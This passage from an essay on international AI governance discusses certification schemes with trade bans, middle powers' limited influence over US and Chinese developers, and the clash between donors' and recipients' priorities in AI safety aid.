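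The rule fails if the uncertified country is too important. If each of the ten gained 60 from trading with it, they would rather lose their certification and the 40 than stop trading. The United States and China are the countries most likely to be that important, because they have the most advanced developers. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It is hard to imagine the US government submitting its regulators to international inspection, or many other governments banning American goods because it refused.

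Import bans are also hard to enforce. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used an uncertified AI system. Export bans on advanced chips look more practical, because few companies make the chips and they have to be physically shipped. But an export ban would not affect open-weight models that a country has already downloaded.

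The proposal includes assistance for countries that are willing but unable. The organisation could monitor developers directly for any government that wanted this, so a country with one small AI company wouldn't need its own institute. It or another body would also share safe AI technology. The proposal combines this help with trade limits, as the Montreal Protocol does, and the combination suits both kinds of weak link better than either measure alone.

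Trager and colleagues want national regulators, rather than international inspectors, to deal with developers in countries that have advanced AI industries. This should help keep trade secrets and dangerous methods from spreading, but the international organisation would see less and might struggle to judge a regulator from its paperwork, as the European Commission did with Angola's. The scheme also needs agreement on minimum standards. The institutes have made a start by agreeing on how to run automated tests, but they are still some way from agreeing on what a model must pass.

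Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could begin without waiting for everyone. That would be easier to arrange, and other countries might join to gain access to the group's market. If the group included neither the United States nor China, however, its market would have to be very attractive.

### How much influence middle powers have

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht doubts that other countries can do much about American and Chinese developers. He argues that safety campaigners have wasted effort trying to influence AI development elsewhere through "middle powers", countries with some weight in the world but without the leading developers. His main example is the European Union's AI Act. Its enforcement has been delayed repeatedly, and he expects that a developer that found a rule too burdensome would ask the American government to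 pressure Europe.

Leicht adds that such rules work best while few politicians are paying attention, because officials can agree on them quietly and companies get used to complying. AI now gets too much political attention for this. The Center on International Cooperation counted 128 speeches out of 194 that mentioned AI at the 2026 General Assembly debate, up from five in 2022. He thinks more pressure from abroad would now make American politicians more hostile to safety rules in general.

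This is a strong objection to the import bans, but Leicht may go too far in dismissing European law. The law's approaching deadlines may have helped make developers' safety frameworks more complete, even if the EU never imposes a large fine. Leicht accepts that the transparency rules may have had some effect, though he doubts that the gain over California's law was worth the effort.

He would rather have middle powers prepare for AI that others build, for example by developing defences against misuse. He thinks criminals may attack these countries early, because their people are rich and their governments less prepared. Their governments can't regulate the most advanced models, so they would have to spend money on defence instead. This advice avoids one difficulty of helping weak links, because a government doesn't need much persuading to protect its own hospitals.

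For the same reason, it weakens a foreign donor's selfish motive to pay. If most of the benefit of a safer Indonesian power grid goes to Indonesians, other countries gain little by financing it. Some defences also protect other countries, such as a repair to software that everyone uses or an early warning of a new kind of attack. Leicht also worries about mass unemployment and wars between unequally equipped countries. Those risks give donors a broader reason to care how middle powers fare, but one that has little to do with the lowest safety standard.

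### Whose priorities the help serves

The consultations before the Global Dialogue give some support to the complaint that safety aid serves donors' priorities. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that, of the groups that made more than 1,500 written submissions, only governments put capacity building first, while most others put safety first. It adds that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say.

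The submissions don't settle the matter, because they were voluntary, not all the governments were poor, and a government that asks for capacity might want help with testing and enforcement. But donors and recipients are likely to have conflicting priorities. A donor may worry most about stolen model weights or an AI-assisted biological attack, while a recipient with no advanced models wants computers, jobs and systems that understand its languages. Polio eradication caused a similar conflict with governments that had more urgent diseases to treat.

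Safety work also draws on scarce specialists. If a country has twenty who could either test foreign models or make AI work in its schools, a donor that hires ten of them for testing leaves ten fewer for the schools, a loss that won't appear in the donor's accounts. Training more specialists would avoid some of this. So would letting a regional body do the tests, provided the countries involved had a say in what it tested for.

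A donor could offer the recipient something it wants in return. Ho and colleagues suggest, more tentatively than in their other proposals, that access to advanced AI could encourage countries to join an international safety regime. For example, a government might get computing power on condition that it secures the data centre and reports incidents. The donor would pay for both and could check the security before sending the most valuable chips. If the recipient later stopped reporting incidents, the donor could withhold new chips and support, but taking back chips it had already sent would be much harder.
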